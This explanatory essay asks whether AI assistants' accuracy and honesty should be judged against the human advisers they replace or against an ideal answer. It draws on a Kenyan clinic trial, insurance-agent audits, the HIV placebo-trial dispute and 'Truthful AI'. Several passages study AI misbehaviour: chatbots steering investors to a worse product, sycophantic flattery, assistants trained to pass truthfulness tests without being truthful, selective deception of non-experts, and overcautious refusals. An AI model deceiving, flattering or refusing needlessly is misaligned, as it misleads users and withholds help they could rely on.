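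Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%), so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher in the AI group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23% lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). Either difference could be due to chance.

The notes improved here too. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. But officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57%, and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. If they were right, much of the tool's good advice never reached the patient.

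### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

This can happen when one group has a larger share of its patients in places where failure is common. In a hypothetical example with two clinics, one has sicker patients than the other.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3%) | 8 failures in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 failures in 200 (1%) | 12 failures in 800 (1.5%) |
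| Both clinics together | 26 failures in 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 failures in 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures in both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are more common. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic and then combines the results.

Penda's patients were spread unevenly in this way. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, while Pipeline treated 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The lottery assigned officers rather than patients, and 103 officers are too few to guarantee an even spread across 16 clinics. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, that would explain the reversal. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Agweyu and colleagues don't report failure rates by clinic. Differences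 between officers could also have contributed.

I trust the adjusted figure more, because it removes differences that have nothing to do with the tool. Adding the patients' age, sex and diagnosis to the analysis changed it only slightly, to 0.72. But the AI group had just eight more treatment failures than the other group, and an estimate that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the adjustment being right. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", adding that it was not statistically significant. Readers would be unlikely to guess from this that the AI group had more failures.

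The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than the count suggests. Most clinics had too few failures to be informative alone, so the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. When that average favours the tool, most of the clinic estimates are likely to as well.

### How much benefit is still possible

If 20 of every 1,000 patients fail treatment without the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77 means four or five fewer failures with it. The interval runs from about nine fewer to two more. A second analysis by the researchers gave a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial makes serious harm to ordinary patients unlikely, but its results are compatible with anything from a worthwhile benefit to none. It was also too small to give much information about rare disasters. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died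 or went into hospital.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The failure rate was so low that even perfect care could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Yet Penda's raters in 2025 had found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool. The two studies defined their outcomes differently, but most of those errors evidently don't make a patient noticeably worse within two weeks, as when an officer prescribes a needless antibiotic for a cold that would clear up anyway.

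A manager might reasonably use the tool anyway. The model's fees came to 4 cents per patient, or about $8 per failure prevented if the tool really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients. That excludes the cost of software and staff. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. These figures only compare the tool with having no tool.

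Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, she would have sent him home. His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, so a trial like this one would have recorded his treatment as a success.

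## Should honesty be judged against the people an assistant replaces?

A health trial counts a recovered patient as a success even if the assistant cited a study that never took place. To judge honesty, an evaluator has to look at what the assistant told the patient. The evaluator might also compare this with what a drug seller or a neighbour would have said, but that comparison suits some parts of honesty better than others.

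People use "honest" loosely to mean being right, showing how sure one is, or not deceiving. Suppose an assistant tells the maize farmer that her plants lack nitrogen. The assistant is right if they do. It conveys its confidence accurately if it sounds about as sure as her description of the leaves justifies. It deceives her if it steers her towards a false belief because that belief suits somebody, such as a fertiliser company that pays for recommendations.

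An assistant's accuracy is worth comparing with that of the people it replaces. A farmer who would otherwise ask her neighbour gains from an assistant that is right more often than the neighbour, even if it scores poorly on accuracy.

An adviser is well calibrated if about 90% of the things he calls 90% certain turn out to be true. An evaluator can check this for an assistant without knowing whose advice it replaces, but the harm from poor calibration depends on that comparison. A farmer who switches from a neighbour who admits his doubts to an assistant that never sounds doubtful loses a sign of when the advice might be wrong, even if the assistant is right more often.

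An assistant's deception shouldn't be judged against that of the people it replaces, because a developer can aim to remove the deception without taking the assistant away. For example, a developer can refuse a fertiliser company's commission, even though no developer can make an assistant right about every crop. The fair comparison is therefore with the same assistant without the deception, even if salesmen deceive people more often.

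If an assistant deceives one customer in ten, and a customer's only other adviser is a salesman who deceives nine in ten, she is better off with the assistant. A regulator who banned it would send her back to the salesman. That is a reason to let her use the assistant while making the company fix it, but it doesn't make the assistant honest.

### What commission-paid advisers tell their clients

Some human advisers set a very low standard for honesty. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent people trained to pose as customers to life-insurance agents in India. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance combines cover with savings, costs far more for the same cover and earns the agent a larger commission. The researchers calculated that a term policy plus a savings account can provide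 over six times as much value as whole life insurance. In 60 pilot visits, the customers described needs that term insurance would meet, but agents recommended it only 9% of the time.

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly varied what the customer needed and what he said he had heard. Some customers wanted affordable cover, which calls for term insurance. Others said they lacked the discipline to save, which might justify a whole life policy. Where term insurance was the right product, 5% of agents recommended only that and 74% recommended only whole life. An agent who wants to close a sale has little reason to correct the buyer, and agents paid about as much attention to the customer's beliefs as to his needs. Needing term insurance raised the chance that an agent would include it in the recommendation by 12 percentage points, and having heard that it was good raised the chance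 by 10.

IFMR LEAD, an Indian research centre, reports in its summary of the study that most agents argued against term insurance even when the customer had asked for it, and gave false information about it. One agent told a customer that it was "not for women". Another offered a whole life policy as term insurance. Some of these agents were presumably lying, but others may have believed what they said, and we can't tell from the audits which ones did.

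Competition improved agents' advice a little. Customers who needed term insurance but leaned towards whole life were 10% more likely to get a recommendation that included term insurance if they said they had talked to another agent. A disclosure rule worked less well. From July 2010, agents had to reveal their commissions on one investment-linked product. They then recommended it much less often and instead sold whole life policies, whose commissions were higher and still hidden.

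American advisers did badly in a less blatant way. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to pose as clients and show financial advisers different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that are profitable for advisers, such as chasing recent gains, and advisers tended to encourage this. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees on clients who already had cheap, well-diversified investments. In a later presentation, Schoar (2025) put the number of visits at more than 450.

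As with clinics, the failure rate depends on which advice a study counts as correct. A European Commission study of 1,200 visits to advisers in 27 countries rated almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. But it counted shares and mutual funds as too risky, and Anagol and colleagues object that standard theory recommends holding some shares. All these studies also concern people with something to sell. A neighbour who gains nothing from the farmer's choice of fertiliser may know less than a dealer but has less reason to mislead her.

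### When the chatbot has something to sell

An assistant can have a conflict of interest too. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, compared biased chatbots with biased people in an online experiment. Participants chose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. Each provider deducted a fee β from every payment *x* and took a share α of the final pot. What the investor keeps is proportional to

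(x − β)(1 − α),

so one provider is better however the market moves. Suppose provider A charges $1 per payment and 10% of the pot, and B charges $4 and 5%. On payments of $20, A leaves $17.10 of each before any growth and B leaves $15.20. On payments of $100, A leaves $89.10 and B $91.20. People find this hard to work out in their heads, but it has a definite right answer, which is rare in financial advice.

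Compared with no advice, the share of correct choices rose by 23.6 percentage points when the researchers instructed a chatbot to promote the better provider, and fell by 29.3 points when they instructed it to promote the worse one. If the sponsor's product is the better one half the time, investors would choose correctly about as often as with no advice.

Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, but less than a chatbot that participants believed came from their bank. The chatbot raised correct choices by 9.9 points more than the advisers did when promoting the better provider, and lowered them by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. The gap was smaller, but remained, when the advisers had professional experience. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice did not clearly change the chatbot's influence.

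Even if we judged a chatbot's honesty against a salesman's, counting how often each misleads people wouldn't be enough. An equally biased chatbot would do more damage because more people would follow its advice.

### The case for holding AI to a higher standard

The best-known argument for a stricter standard comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They define the relevant terms narrowly:

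- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. An insurance agent who sincerely believes term insurance isn't for women is honest but deluded, so what he tells customers about it is false.

Evans and colleagues would regulate truthfulness before honesty. Outsiders can often check whether a statement is true, but it is hard to establish what an AI system believes, or whether "belief" applies to it. Rewarding honesty alone could also backfire, because a system trained with rewards both for saying what it believes and for stating a convenient falsehood may come to believe the falsehood.

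No system can be right every time, so "Truthful AI" proposes a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A statement that is more likely true than false can still be negligent if it sounds far more certain than it should. A statement can also be negligent even if the speaker didn't mean to deceive and no one was harmed.

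The baseline for this standard is the ability of other AI systems at the time, so it rises as they improve. A chatbot that repeats a local myth about maize to a farmer fails if a current system could have avoided the mistake, even if the farmer's neighbour believes the same myth.

People don't have to meet such a strict standard. Laws against falsehood often require an intention to deceive, proof of harm, or both. One reason Evans and colleagues give for treating AI differently is that the usual restraints on lying may not work. A person who lies risks punishment and the loss of friends. A company that wants to deceive people on a large scale needs employees to do it, and any of them might report it. A chatbot doesn't risk losing friends, and its owner needs few accomplices and can blame a malfunction.

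The other reason is that an assistant's honesty is easier to check than a person's. Developers could test an assistant before release, record everything it tells people and let examiners check any statement that someone challenges. Doing the same to people would require constant surveillance. Another argument is that people's freedom to lie, for instance to protect their privacy, deserves more protection than a machine's.

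They accept that some falsehoods do good, such as a kind remark about a bad haircut or a counsellor's lie that stops someone from hurting himself. They propose labelling fiction as fiction, letting assistants decline to answer, and allowing a few supervised exceptions. These measures cover most cases, but someone who asks about a bad haircut will probably take a refusal to comment as criticism.

The argument about the usual restraints seems stronger. It explains why a developer can't simply borrow the standard that applies to a neighbour, which relies on the neighbour having something to lose. The argument about cost depends on how well assistants can avoid falsehoods, which nobody could be sure of in 2021.

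### Replies to the proposal

*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a long reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that no examiner can measure truth directly. It therefore calls an assistant "credible" if it passes examiners' tests, meaning that it rarely says anything they recognise as badly false. A company that wants its assistant to pass will train it to be credible, which may not be the same as training it to be truthful.

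A system with a reason to mislead people could still do it through stories, emotional pressure or carefully chosen facts. The reply compares a truthfulness standard to forbidding a chess program from giving checkmate with its queen, since an ordinary player would still lose. Users who know that an assistant has passed a truthfulness test may also lower their guard against the methods the test doesn't cover. The reply concludes that such standards would do more harm than good in the near term.

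This is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof of honesty, but a less convincing reason to tolerate plain falsehoods, since the reply concedes that removing some ways of manipulating people would usually help somewhat. The Indian agents could have misled their customers without saying anything false, but the falsehoods presumably made it easier.

Others worry about who would do the judging. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Truthful AI*, one commenter feared "Ministries of Truth" that would train assistants to follow a party line and then certify them as trustworthy. Another accused an American fact-checking site of reading a claim by Donald Trump literally and a similar one by Joe Biden loosely. Someone replied that every such institution makes some mistakes, and asked how well fact-checkers do across all their verdicts and compared with the alternatives. A realistic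 baseline is sensible there because the question is how accurate the checkers are. On the Alignment Forum, someone responding to similar worries about *Truthful AI* suggested that people could choose whether to adopt a standard, and choose among competing bodies to apply it.

The Effective Altruism Forum discussion also describes a scoring method that was left out of the paper. It raises each statement's probability of being false to the fourth power before adding them up. Four statements that are each 25% likely to be false then score 4 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.016, while one certain falsehood scores 1. A simple sum would rate the two cases the same. The fourth power was a guess, but it reflects the reasonable view that one certain falsehood is worse than several statements that are each probably true.

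### Measuring how often assistants guess

When the proposal appeared, AI systems were far from meeting it. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions, found that the large models of the time were much less truthful than people. Its questions needed no specialised knowledge, and a good score didn't show that a model would be truthful about medicine or law.

A more recent measure looks at what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline. Its "hallucination rate" is

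wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers).

In other words, of the questions a model failed to get right, it is the share that the model answered wrongly.

A rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the model's answers are wrong. The table shows two invented assistants that each answer 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
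| Knows a lot, rarely declines | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Knows less, often declines | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |

People can rely more on an answer from the first assistant than on one from the second, even though the first has a much higher hallucination rate and is worse at recognising the limits of its knowledge. The rate also doesn't distinguish a bluff from a sincere mistake, to the extent that this distinction applies to a model at all. An assistant could score 0% by declining every question, so the rate is only informative alongside the number of correct answers.

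A matching figure for neighbours or doctors would be useful but hard to get. Someone would have to put the same questions to people in ordinary life and record "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer. Most audits record whether the provider was right and give no credit for admitting ignorance. People also seem likely to bluff more with a paying customer than with a researcher, so the same person's rate could differ between the two.

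The Indian clinic audits allow a rough calculation. Out of 100 visits in rural Madhya Pradesh, about 4 patients heard a correct diagnosis, 29 heard one that was at least partly wrong and 67 heard none. The firm's formula divides the 29 by the 96 patients who didn't hear a correct diagnosis, which gives roughly 30%. It would be wrong to use that figure to rank the providers against AI models, because the models answer completely different questions, and a provider who gave no diagnosis hadn't admitted that he didn't know and often handed over medicine anyway.

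How often people bluff matters less than it seems to when deciding whether an assistant should guess less, because an assistant that doesn't know the answer can nearly always say so. If a village healer bluffs 30% of the time, the patient is used to that, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to let the assistant bluff too.

### What people believe after asking a chatbot

Whether people end up better informed is a question of accuracy, so here an assistant should be compared with what people would otherwise use. In the early trials, chatbot users did better than people who looked nothing up and about as well as people who searched the web. Tappin reports that a later British trial found the same pattern with more advanced chatbots and a wider range of topics, including immigration and climate change.

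Experts were harder to match. Comparisons with expert texts, from bodies such as the World Health Organization, gave mixed results. In another study, fact-checks by the old GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT were less helpful than those by researchers who followed best practice when people had to tell true headlines from false ones. But few people would otherwise have read a World Health Organization report on the subject, so the comparison with web search is more informative for most users.

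The same essay discusses chatbots that campaigners instruct to change people's votes. These chatbots often make inaccurate claims, as political advertisements do. Tappin is one of the strongest advocates of realistic baselines, yet he writes that this comparison doesn't excuse the chatbots, because we should want them to do better than the average political ad. That seems right. If a campaign replaces a misleading advertisement with a slightly less misleading chatbot, voters may be better informed, but the campaign is still misleading them.

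### Flattery from chatbots, friends and strangers

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, is harder to classify. The *Science* study found that chatbots approved of actions 49% more often than humans did, which is a relative difference. If the humans had approved of 40 actions out of 100, for example, the chatbots would have approved of about 60.

The study also included experiments in which people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most people's friends would be. Tappin therefore objects that the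 experiments compare two kinds of AI. Like the 49% figure, which is based on strangers and columnists, they don't show whether a person who has fallen out with her sister does worse by asking a chatbot than by asking her husband.

His objection succeeds against the claim that chatbots make quarrels worse than they would otherwise have been, because that claim needs the husband's answer as a baseline. But the objection doesn't settle whether the chatbot was honest. If the user described plainly unfair behaviour and the chatbot praised it to keep her happy, the praise was misleading whatever her husband would have said. For a developer deciding whether to train the flattery out, comparing a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one is close to the right experiment, although a chatbot told to condemn the user is a poor model of an honest one.

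*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) also used human advice from Reddit. For 50 requests for help with self-discipline, it compared the top-voted reply and another popular one with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. People whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, rated the replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked both models above the best human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

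GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. So raters can prefer the adviser that flatters more, even when they have experience giving advice. An evaluator who used these preferences to measure honesty could reward flattery. None of the six ratings covered whether the advice was true, and nobody checked what happened to the people who had asked for help.

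Using the top-voted reply makes the Reddit baseline harder to beat, since most people who post there also get worse replies, but that reply is still advice from a stranger. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 undergraduates about AI advisers, and many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with one that acted like a friend than with one that acted like a coach.

### Why equal error rates can do unequal harm

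One adviser can be much safer to rely on than another who is equally accurate. Suppose two advisers each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. The first sounds equally sure every time, while the second marks 25 of her answers as doubtful, including 15 of her 20 mistakes. A listener who checks those 25 answers elsewhere is left with 5 mistakes. If he checked 25 of the first adviser's answers at random, he would catch about 5 mistakes and be left with about 15.

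Fluent writing makes this worse because readers often take it as a sign of knowledge. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call confident, plausible answers that contain subtle mistakes or misleading references "careless speech". They argue that such mistakes could gradually make public knowledge worse and more uniform, and that the law should require companies to reduce them. Like the ban on negligent falsehoods, this requirement would apply even where nobody meant to deceive.

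The maize farmer can judge her neighbour without relying on how he talks. She can look at his field, remember how his last tip turned out, and consider whether he has fertiliser to sell. These clues help her even though people who pass on advice tend to leave out how reliable it is. A chatbot gives her fewer clues. It has no field, its last tip may have been about a different subject, and she may not know who paid for the chatbot. Evans and colleagues suggest questioning the assistant further, for example by asking whether a trusted third party would call its last statement misleading. But this works only if she thinks to ask and the assistant answers truthfully.

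Errors also do more harm when many people share them. If 100 farmers each ask a different neighbour about a new pest, and each neighbour independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 10 farmers will get bad advice, and very rarely more than 20. If they all ask one assistant that also has a 10% chance of being wrong but tells everyone the same thing, the average is still 10, but there is now a 10% chance that all 100 farmers get bad advice at once.

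In general, if *n* people each have a chance *p* of getting a wrong answer, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the variance in the number of people misled is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If 100 farmers each have a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer, the number who get one has a standard deviation of 3 when errors are independent and 30 when everyone gets the same answer. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors raises it from 3 to about 10. This matters because a farmer whose crop fails can often borrow grain from relatives, unless their crops have failed for the same reason.

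Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two neighbours are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If both repeat answers from the same chatbot, and it is wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong 10% of the time. The Malawian research suggests that farmers are more willing to try something after hearing about it from two people, so the apparent agreement could persuade a farmer without giving her any more evidence.

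Real cases fall somewhere in between. Neighbours share mistakes too, especially beliefs that everyone in the district grew up with. And assistants don't always give the same answer. GPT-4o sent one person with a terrible headache to emergency care and told another to lie down. An assistant's shared error is also easier to correct, since a developer can fix it for millions of people at once, while a village myth has to be corrected one farmer at a time. But somebody has to notice the error first, and Evans and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could tell the truth to people who know the subject and falsehoods to those who don't.

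## When is the ideal answer the right standard, and when the realistic alternative?

Suppose a mother has a feverish child at ten at night and a bottle of medicine with no instructions, and she asks an assistant how much to give. In this invented example, the assistant's answers lead to a dangerous dose for 1 parent in 100. A developer who compares those answers only with the ideal may decide that this is too many and train the assistant to tell parents to ask a pharmacist instead. Parents who can't reach one have to guess, and guesses lead to a dangerous dose 6 times in 100, so refusing makes dangerous doses six times as common among these parents.

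Refusing can also turn out better. If 90 of every 100 parents ring a pharmacist after a refusal, and pharmacists' advice leads to a dangerous dose only 0.2% of the time, the number of dangerous doses per 100 parents is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.78,

which is slightly lower than 1. But the assistant can also give its best answer and urge the parent to check it. If a share *s* of parents check and then follow the pharmacist, there are 1 − 0.8*s* dangerous doses per 100 parents. That is better than refusing as long as at least 28% of them check.

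### Why an imperfect answer may be worth giving

Advice to see a doctor is useful only to someone who can see one. In the villages of Madhya Pradesh, an assistant that refused to answer would mostly send people to untrained healers, and holding assistants to a strict standard does nothing to improve those healers.

Developers also have a reason to refuse too often. A wrong answer leaves a transcript that a journalist or lawyer can use against the company, but if the assistant refuses and a mother guesses the dose, nobody records her guess.

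People who make this argument often haven't measured the alternative. A company can truthfully say that its assistant is better than no advice even when most of its users have other sources of advice. In the West Health survey, for example, most of the Americans who had asked AI about their health also saw a health care provider.

### What the ideal answer is good for

A developer who learns that her assistant scores 25 points higher than the maize farmer's neighbour knows that it is useful, but not how to improve it. For that, she needs to see the 40 answers in every hundred that it got wrong and know what the right ones were.

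The ideal answer also gives a developer a steadier baseline. An assistant's lead over human advisers can grow because the advisers have got worse, or shrink because they have started using AI, so she can't rely on it to tell whether this year's model is better than last year's. The ideal isn't completely fixed either, since experts change their minds and sometimes disagree, as they do about tuberculosis care in Mumbai. So to compare models over time, she has to score them all against the same list of right answers.

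Comparing an assistant only with the advice people would otherwise get can also hide worse service to poorer users. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in a language whose speakers are mostly poor. Without it, the English speakers would have been right 80% of the time and the others 40%. The assistant adds 10 right answers per hundred for the English speakers and 30 for the others, so a company that reported only these gains could present its weaker version as its greater success. Compared with an ideal assistant that is always right, the weaker version falls 30 short and the English version 10. The company has good reason to keep offering the weaker version, since it helps its users so much, and to improve it next, since it still falls further short.

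Users may also believe they are getting something close to the ideal. If an assistant writes like a doctor, a patient may rely on it as she would on a doctor, and skip the checks she would make on a neighbour's tip. She may not know that its developer only meant it to give better advice than the neighbour. This seems a better argument for telling users how reliable the assistant is than for demanding perfection, because doctors fall well short of perfection too.

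### The dispute over HIV trials

In the late 1990s, medical researchers argued bitterly over the same choice of baseline. A 1994 trial had shown that an intensive course of the drug zidovudine (AZT) cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers by about two-thirds. The course soon became standard in rich countries, but it cost about $800, according to The New York Review of Books. Researchers hoped that a shorter course, at about $50, would also work. They tested cheaper treatments against placebos in at least 15 trials, mostly in Africa and Thailand.

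Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, attacked the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. They objected mainly that the control groups went without a drug researchers already knew was effective. Two similar studies in the United States had given every participant access to AZT or related drugs.

Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, supported them in an editorial, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries* (1997). She criticised the defence that the women "would not receive antiretroviral treatment anyway". She compared it to the excuses for the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor black men long after penicillin became widely available. Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over the comparison.

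Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the American health agencies that funded many of the trials, wrote the best-known reply. Their 1997 paper, *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*, argued that a trial should look for treatments that could realistically benefit the people where it takes place. Nobody had shown that the full course worked in those countries, and those countries couldn't afford it. It also required more medical monitoring than they could provide, according to the summary of the reply in The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?* Varmus and Satcher argued that a placebo group would show definitively whether the short course was safe and effective there.

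Lurie and Wolfe wanted researchers to compare short courses with one close to the full course rather than with a placebo. The two designs measure different things. Suppose that 24% of babies catch HIV without treatment, 12% with the short course and 8% with the full course. A placebo trial would show that the short course prevents 12 infections per 100 births. The other trial would show that the short course allows 4 more infections per 100 births than the full course does. A health ministry that can't afford the full course mainly needs the first figure.

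The placebo trial is also quicker, because detecting a large difference takes fewer women. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 160 women per group if it compared the short course with a placebo, and about 880 per group if it compared the short course with the full course. Defenders of the placebo trials argued that faster results would save more babies, but some of the babies who caught HIV in the meantime had mothers who had received placebos.

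In February 1998 a Thai trial found that the short course cut infections by 51%. The researchers then stopped using placebos in Thailand and Côte d'Ivoire. *Clinical trials in developing countries* (Studdert and Brennan, 1998) reports that both sides claimed the result vindicated them. Defenders had a clear answer from a placebo trial, and critics could point out that the drug would have protected some of the babies in the control group.

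Studdert and Brennan also describe how their own ethics committee at Harvard rejected a placebo group in a proposed trial in Thailand, partly because comparing short courses with a longer one would achieve the study's main goals. The committee also doubted that giving no treatment met even Thailand's existing standard of care, and had heard that a regimen close to the full course would soon be widely available there. If so, a placebo was no longer the realistic alternative, which shows why anyone who defends a low baseline as realistic has to check that it still is.

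The trial went ahead without placebos, and Public Citizen's *Statement Concerning an Ethical NEJM Study* (2000) presented it as proof that the earlier trials could have done the same. The trial does show that placebo-free trials are feasible. But comparing AZT regimens can't by itself show how much better the shortest one is than no treatment, and by 2000 the placebo trials had already shown that.

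### What the Declaration of Helsinki requires

The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research. Its 2013 version, as quoted in *A call to revise the Declaration of Helsinki’s placebo guidelines*, required researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one, with two exceptions. They could use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment existed, and they could use something less effective than the best proven one if they had compelling scientific reasons.

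The current version, from October 2024, keeps this structure. Researchers can use the second exception only if participants face no additional risk of "serious or irreversible harm" from missing the best proven treatment. HIV infection in a baby is serious and irreversible, so scientific convenience could not justify the placebo groups today. Defenders of the placebo groups would have to argue that the full course was not yet "proven" for the countries in question. The Declaration doesn't say that the best treatment a country can afford is good enough.

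This doesn't rule out trials of AI assistants in which the control group relies on its usual sources of advice. At Penda Health in Nairobi, clinical officers in the control group treated patients as they normally would, and nobody had proved that the AI tool improved patients' health. If later trials prove that it prevents serious harm, researchers will find it harder to justify withholding it from a control group.

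### Where the comparison with AI advice breaks down

The HIV dispute was about what researchers owe the people in a trial. Lurie and Wolfe didn't object to the short course, and the trial they praised was designed to test several versions of it. So the dispute isn't a reason to keep a useful but imperfect assistant from people who have nothing better.

The researchers also decided who went without treatment, whereas a company that releases an assistant usually leaves its users' other sources in place. A refusal is closer to a placebo, because the company withholds something it could have given. But the user knows she didn't get an answer and can look elsewhere, while a woman who received a placebo didn't know she was going untreated.

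Cost also matters less for AI than in the HIV case. The full course of AZT cost 16 times as much as the short one, and a poor country could reasonably choose the cheaper drug course. A model's answer costs so little that one from a better model may still be cheap at several times the price, so a developer who offers poorer users a worse assistant needs a stronger justification than the ministries had. But having doctors check every answer is expensive, so the decision whether to provide that is more like the one in the HIV case.

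Finally, an evaluator can use written cases to compare an assistant with the ideal without putting patients at risk, whereas the HIV researchers could only learn how each treatment performed by giving it to pregnant women.

### Benefit as being better off than otherwise

Many philosophers hold that something benefits a person if it leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been, and harms her if it leaves her worse off. This view, called the counterfactual comparative account of benefit and harm, has the form Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), where *Y* is how well the person's life goes. On this account, whether an assistant benefits someone depends on her realistic alternative.

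The account is hard to defend when another source would have done the same harm. Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong weedkiller and a farmer loses her crop. If she hadn't asked the chatbot, her dealer would have sold her the same product. She is no worse off, so on this account the chatbot didn't harm her. The dealer didn't harm her either, because she never asked him. Yet she lost her crop by following bad advice. If every popular chatbot would have given the same answer, each company could say that its product made no difference.

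In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, because the other shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The same reasoning would let a regulator hold several companies responsible for a mistake that all their chatbots make.

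The right standard can also depend on what the person judging could change. Removing one chatbot wouldn't have saved the crop, so a regulator deciding whether to remove it should count its effect on this farmer as zero. Its developer could have saved the crop by correcting the answer, and so should count the full loss.

A different problem arises when the baseline is unjust. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every morning. The owner offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer of a benefit when compared with what would otherwise happen, but a threat when compared with how the owner ought to behave.

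Suppose a health ministry employs a village doctor who is often absent, and gives the village a chatbot instead of making sure he turns up. The villagers may well be better off than before. But the ministry owed them a doctor, so it can't claim credit by comparing the chatbot with the absence it failed to fix. A charity that offered the same chatbot would have a better claim to have helped, because it wasn't responsible for the doctor.

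The HIV trials raised this problem too. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* criticizes the debate for concentrating on methods and ignoring that treatments existed but were unaffordable. The realistic alternative was "no treatment" partly because of AZT's price, which could change. In March 1998, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a price cut for pregnant women in poor countries.

A company can benefit poor villagers and still exploit them. It might demand their medical records in return for its help, and they might accept a bad bargain because they have no alternative. If the company asks for nothing in return, it is more persuasive to argue that a company free to offer nothing can hardly be wrong to offer something that helps. Brock (2002), in *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials in Third World Countries*, rejected the charge that the offer to take part in the HIV trials was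 coercive. He thought that promising participants future care would address exploitation better than promising to make the drug generally available in the country. A similar commitment for a chatbot trial would be to keep the service running for participants.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Its view of refusals is similar to the argument for the realistic alternative. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside, though sometimes one worth accepting. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider, among other factors, how much its help adds to what is freely available.

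The company doesn't make honesty depend on the alternatives in this way. Claude should basically never tell lies, including white lies that many people consider harmless. That fits the earlier conclusion that other people's deception doesn't excuse deception by an assistant.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, care, includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Neither value depends on what the user would otherwise have relied on.

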